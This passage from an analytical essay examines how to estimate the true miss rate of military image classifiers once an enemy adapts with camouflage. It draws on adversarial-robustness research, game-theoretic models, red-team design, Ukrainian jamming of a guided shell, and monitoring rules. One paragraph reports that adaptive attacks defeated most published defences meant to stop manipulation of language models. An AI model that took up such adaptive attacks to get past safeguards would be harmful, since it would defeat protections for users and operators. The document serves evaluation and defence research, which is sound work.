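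On ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the right answer for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. The error rate against any alteration within that radius is therefore at most about 51%.

A certified radius of 0.5 is much smaller than the alteration a camouflage net would make. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a typical input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. An alteration of length 0.5 spread evenly over the whole image would change each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary digital photograph. A net that darkened a patch of 20 × 20 pixels by 0.3 would make an alteration of length 10.4, about twenty times the radius, so the certificate is valid but does not cover the net.

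### Attacks designed for some other model

The lower bound from a red team is loose if the attack is weak. A common shortcut is to test every model against the same countermeasures. This makes the models easy to compare, but a real enemy would design its countermeasures for the model it faced.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine image-classifier defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Attacks tailored to the individual defences defeated six of them completely and one partly.

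Two years later, Croce and Hein put together a standard set of strong attacks, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published models. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that accuracy under attack was lower than the original researchers had claimed in all cases but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack then became a common test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used it to measure an accuracy of about 74% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a record at the time. The best ordinary classifiers get close to 100% on the same photographs when they are unaltered. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so the 74% might fall further against an attacker who studied that particular network.

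Developers still test defences against old attacks despite these corrections. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. Relying on old attacks to test a target classifier would be the same mistake, although it is a different kind of system from a language model.

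These numbers may not carry over to a battlefield, because the attackers edited digital files and usually knew everything about the model. In RAND's desert trials, patches that had almost eliminated detections in digital tests had little effect from the air. A digital test therefore probably overestimates what a crew can do with paint and nets. A test that uses only off-the-shelf attacks has the opposite problem and probably underestimates a determined enemy. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out. Avoiding both requires physical countermeasures designed for the model under test.

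In a game, an underestimate of this kind can cause a much larger error in the predicted miss rate. Suppose model B misses 8% when the enemy uses no disguise, and a disguise is worthwhile to the enemy only if it raises that rate by more than 30 points. A red team uses an old disguise and measures a 35% miss rate, but a disguise designed for B would reach 45%. The analysts calculate a gain of 27 points from the red team's result, so they predict that the enemy won't use a disguise and that B will miss 8%. The true gain is 37 points, so the enemy uses the disguise and B misses 45%. A 10-point error in the measurement has led to a 37-point error in the prediction.

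### From trials to an equilibrium

A hypothetical test programme for the same two models can show how testers might estimate the equilibrium error rate. The testers first list the enemy's moves, which are to do nothing, shield heat or disguise shape. They should also ask soldiers whose job is to hide vehicles what the list leaves out, because it previously omitted the tarpaulin.

Next they measure the miss rate for every pair of model and move. Suppose they run 200 independent trials per pair, 1,200 in all, and happen to get exactly the rates in the original table.

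| Model and enemy move | Misses in 200 trials | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, nothing | 10 | 5% | 2.7–9.0% |
| A, heat shielded | 80 | 40% | 33.5–46.9% |
| A, shape disguised | 20 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% |
| B, nothing | 16 | 8% | 5.0–12.6% |
| B, heat shielded | 24 | 12% | 8.2–17.2% |
| B, shape disguised | 70 | 35% | 28.7–41.8% |

They would count false alarms the same way, on trials with non-targets. The clean-record formula applies to any pair in which the classifier misses no targets.

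The third job is to estimate the burden of each countermeasure on the enemy. Timing a crew measures that burden in hours, but analysts must express it in percentage points of misses to use it in the game. They can use the enemy's past decisions to convert it. Suppose that disguise would have raised an older classifier's miss rate from 10% to 32%, and the enemy used it. The burden of disguise must then have been equivalent to less than 22 points. Against model B disguise gains the enemy 27 points, so the enemy will use it again unless the burden has grown. If the enemy had instead known about the older classifier and left its vehicles plain, the burden would have been more than 22 points, and the analysts would still be unsure whether the enemy would use disguise against B.

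One such observation can narrow the estimate more than thousands of trials can, but it is easy to misread. An enemy that left its vehicles undisguised might not have known that a classifier was looking for them, and an enemy that disguised them might have been trying to fool human observers.

Suppose the analysts settle on 20 points for heat shielding and 30 for disguise. To solve the game, they still have to decide what each side can observe.

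| What the enemy sees | What the fielder does | Equilibrium miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use | Always uses B | 8% |
| The odds, but not the draw | Uses A just under 52% of the time | 6.5% |
| Neither, and both sides choose at once | Uses A about 52% of the time | 8.4% |

In the last row, the enemy shields heat on 3 missions out of 31 and otherwise does nothing. The fielder then has no preference between the models, since A misses 5 + 35 × 3/31 per cent and B misses 8 + 4 × 3/31 per cent, both equal to 8.4 per cent. Analysts who disagreed about which version of the game to use would still produce estimates less than two percentage points apart.

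### How sure the answer is

Measurement error matters much more. Model B's 8% depends on the enemy losing more from disguise than the 27 points it gains. With 200 trials for each rate, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 19 to 35 points. Even if the analysts knew that the loss was exactly 30 points, they couldn't be sure that the enemy would leave its vehicles plain. They would need about 1,300 trials per rate to distinguish a gain of 27 points from a loss of 30.

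An ordinary confidence interval is a poor way to report this uncertainty, because the miss rate is likely to be around either 8% or 35%, rather than in between. As with uncertainty about the type of enemy, the analysts should report both rates and the chance of each. Suppose their uncertainty about the cost of disguise follows a normal distribution with a mean of 30 points and a standard deviation of 5. The table gives approximate results for model B.

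| Trials for each rate | Knowledge of the cost | Chance that the enemy disguises | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Uncertain | 32% | 16.6% |
| Unlimited | Uncertain | 27% | 15.4% |
| 200 | Exact | 22% | 13.9% |
| 1,300 | Exact | 2% | 8.7% |

Unlimited testing alone would lower the chance of disguise only from 32% to 27%. In this example, a programme that can fund either more trials or better intelligence about the enemy's costs should fund the intelligence first. Further trials become much more useful once those costs are known.

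The fielder can choose between models much more reliably than it can estimate the error rate. Against A, the enemy gains 35 points by shielding heat and loses about 20, and these errors will very rarely reverse so large a difference. A will therefore miss about 40% of vehicles. B will miss either about 8% or about 35%. The fielder can't tell which, but it should choose B because both rates are lower than A's. The choice would be harder if the fielder also had a model like C in the earlier example, which missed 17% of vehicles whatever the enemy did.

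### Letting people play the enemy

A programme could avoid much of the arithmetic by giving red teams the enemy's problem. Each team would get vehicles, materials, time and a description of the classifier. The testers would score each team on how many of its vehicles escaped and could still do their job. A team that spent two days fitting a disguise would lose two days of training or movement, so nobody would have to convert hours into percentage points. The miss rate would then directly measure the classifier's error after the red team had adapted to it.

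The number of teams limits how well a test programme can estimate the equilibrium error rate. Suppose five teams make 100 runs each against model B. Three see little point in disguise and escape 8%, 9% and 12% of the time. Two use it and escape 31% and 35% of the time. The classifier misses the vehicle in 95 of the 500 runs, or 19%.

If the tester treated the 500 runs as independent trials, the confidence interval would be about 16% to 22%. But the error rate varies mainly between teams, and there are only five teams. An interval based on the five team averages is about 3% to 35%, and adding runs for the same teams would hardly narrow it.

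The average may also be the wrong figure to plan for. If enemy units share what they learn, they can all copy the most successful unit. The fielder should then prepare for a rate close to 35%, provided that the best team's countermeasure was cheap enough for every unit to use. If the units work separately and have little idea of who is escaping and why, the rate might stay nearer the average of 19%.

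Another weakness of red teams on the fielder's own side is that they may share the fielder's assumptions. They read the same manuals and know which countermeasures the designers had in mind. Their vehicles and supplies may also differ from the enemy's. Testers can partly check for these problems by asking teams to devise countermeasures to a classifier that a real enemy has already faced. If the teams' choices resemble the enemy's, the fielder has some reason to trust their responses to the next classifier.

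### A guided shell in Ukraine

There is little public evidence of how a real enemy's adaptation changes a weapon's performance. The best-known example is the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers to a set of coordinates using satellite navigation. It doesn't sense its target or classify anything.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in written testimony in March 2024 that the shell had a 70% success rate in hitting targets when Ukrainian forces first used it. Six weeks later, he said, the rate was 6% because Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare. The *Washington Post* article *Russian jamming leaves some high-tech U.S. weapons ineffective in Ukraine*, published in May 2024, cited confidential Ukrainian assessments that put the success rate below 10%. Ukraine had by then stopped using the shells.

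One can't calculate a confidence interval for either percentage without knowing how many shells it is based on. The targets and firing distances may also have changed over the six weeks. But a fall from 70% to 6% is hard to explain by chance or an unlucky choice of targets, and both accounts attribute it to jamming.

The first figure may have been accurate. Someone who counted hits in the opening weeks would have measured real performance against the enemy in combat, but would still have had a bad forecast for the second month. In terms of the classifier game, the count came after the fielder's move but before the enemy's reply.

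Camouflage may spread more slowly than jamming did, because one jammer can affect every shell that comes into range and its operator can adjust it without touching a vehicle. The jamming example shows that adaptation can remove most of a weapon's effectiveness within weeks, but a fielder can't use it to predict how quickly an enemy would learn to fool an image classifier.

The Pentagon's current plans make the timing of such counts more important. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter in which two officials say the department will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to choose which autonomous systems to expand. Combat results reflect the enemy's real costs and knowledge, which no test range can fully reproduce. But an enemy may ignore a prototype it meets ten times and adapt quickly once it meets thousands.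 The department could therefore expand a system because of results that the expansion itself would make obsolete. Competitions could reduce this risk if the opposing team had time to study each system and adapt to it before the final score.

### How soon an estimate expires

RAND's report on adversarial attacks described a cycle in which the enemy introduces a countermeasure, then the fielder notices it and retrains its model. This cycle determines how long a measured error rate remains useful.

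Let E be the number of days the enemy needs to answer a new model, N the days the fielder then needs to notice, and P the days it needs to patch the model. If the miss rate is m₀ before the enemy's answer and m₁ from then until the patch, the average over one full cycle is

(E × m₀ + (N + P) × m₁) / (E + N + P).

Suppose that disguise is easy, that model B's miss rate rises from 8% to 35% once the enemy adapts, and that each patch brings it back to 8% until the enemy adapts again.

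| Days until the enemy adapts | Days to notice | Days to patch | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 17.0% |
| 60 | 60 | 10 | 22.5% |
| 60 | 20 | 180 | 28.8% |
| 15 | 20 | 10 | 26.0% |

In every row, the 8% error rate holds for only E days. After that, the rate depends on how quickly the fielder responds, so a slow approval process can do as much harm as a clever enemy.

A test programme can measure P by giving the developers images of a new countermeasure and timing them until an approved update reaches the field. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive already requires similar tests to confirm that the developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and officials must check this again before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service. The directive also requires appropriate testing of any later change to the system, so each patch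 needs its own tests, and the time they take counts towards P.

N is harder to measure because a missed vehicle leaves no record in the classifier's output. The fielder needs a supply of real targets found by other means, such as human observers or another sensor, to check whether the classifier recognised them. Suppose it checks them in groups of 20 and raises an alert if the classifier missed five or more. A group would trigger a false alert about 2% of the time if the miss rate were 8%, and an alert 88% of the time if the rate rose to 35%. At five verified targets a week, the fielder would probably notice the change within about four weeks, or a little later if it began partway through a group. At one a week, it would need about five months.

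These checks work only if the other source doesn't share the classifier's weakness. If a disguise also fools the human observers, the disguised vehicles will be missing from the verified sample.

Many programmes may not have such checks. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage and may plan monitoring later. Without monitoring, N has no upper limit, and a project could keep using its last test result long after the enemy had made it wrong.

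To deal with this, the 2023 directive requires the military service that owns a weapon to provide for monitoring that identifies when changes in the system or its surroundings call for more tests. It also requires new senior approval for a modified version of an autonomous weapon if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those on which the earlier approval was based. The approval rule applies only to modified weapons, so if the enemy changes and the weapon doesn't, monitoring has to detect the change.

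E is the one quantity that no test can measure in advance, because it depends on when the enemy discovers the classifier, how hard it works on a countermeasure and how fast it can supply its crews. The fielder could time its red teams, but they start on an assigned date, so their times would not include discovery. Records of how quickly the same enemy countered earlier systems would be better evidence, though one fast countermeasure to a guided shell is weak evidence of how quickly the enemy will counter an image classifier.

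The fielder can avoid guessing E by attaching a condition to each estimate instead of a date. For model B, the entry might read "8%, until the classifier misses five of any 20 verified targets". An intelligence report that the enemy had ordered a large quantity of disguise material could also end the estimate's validity, before any vehicle had escaped.
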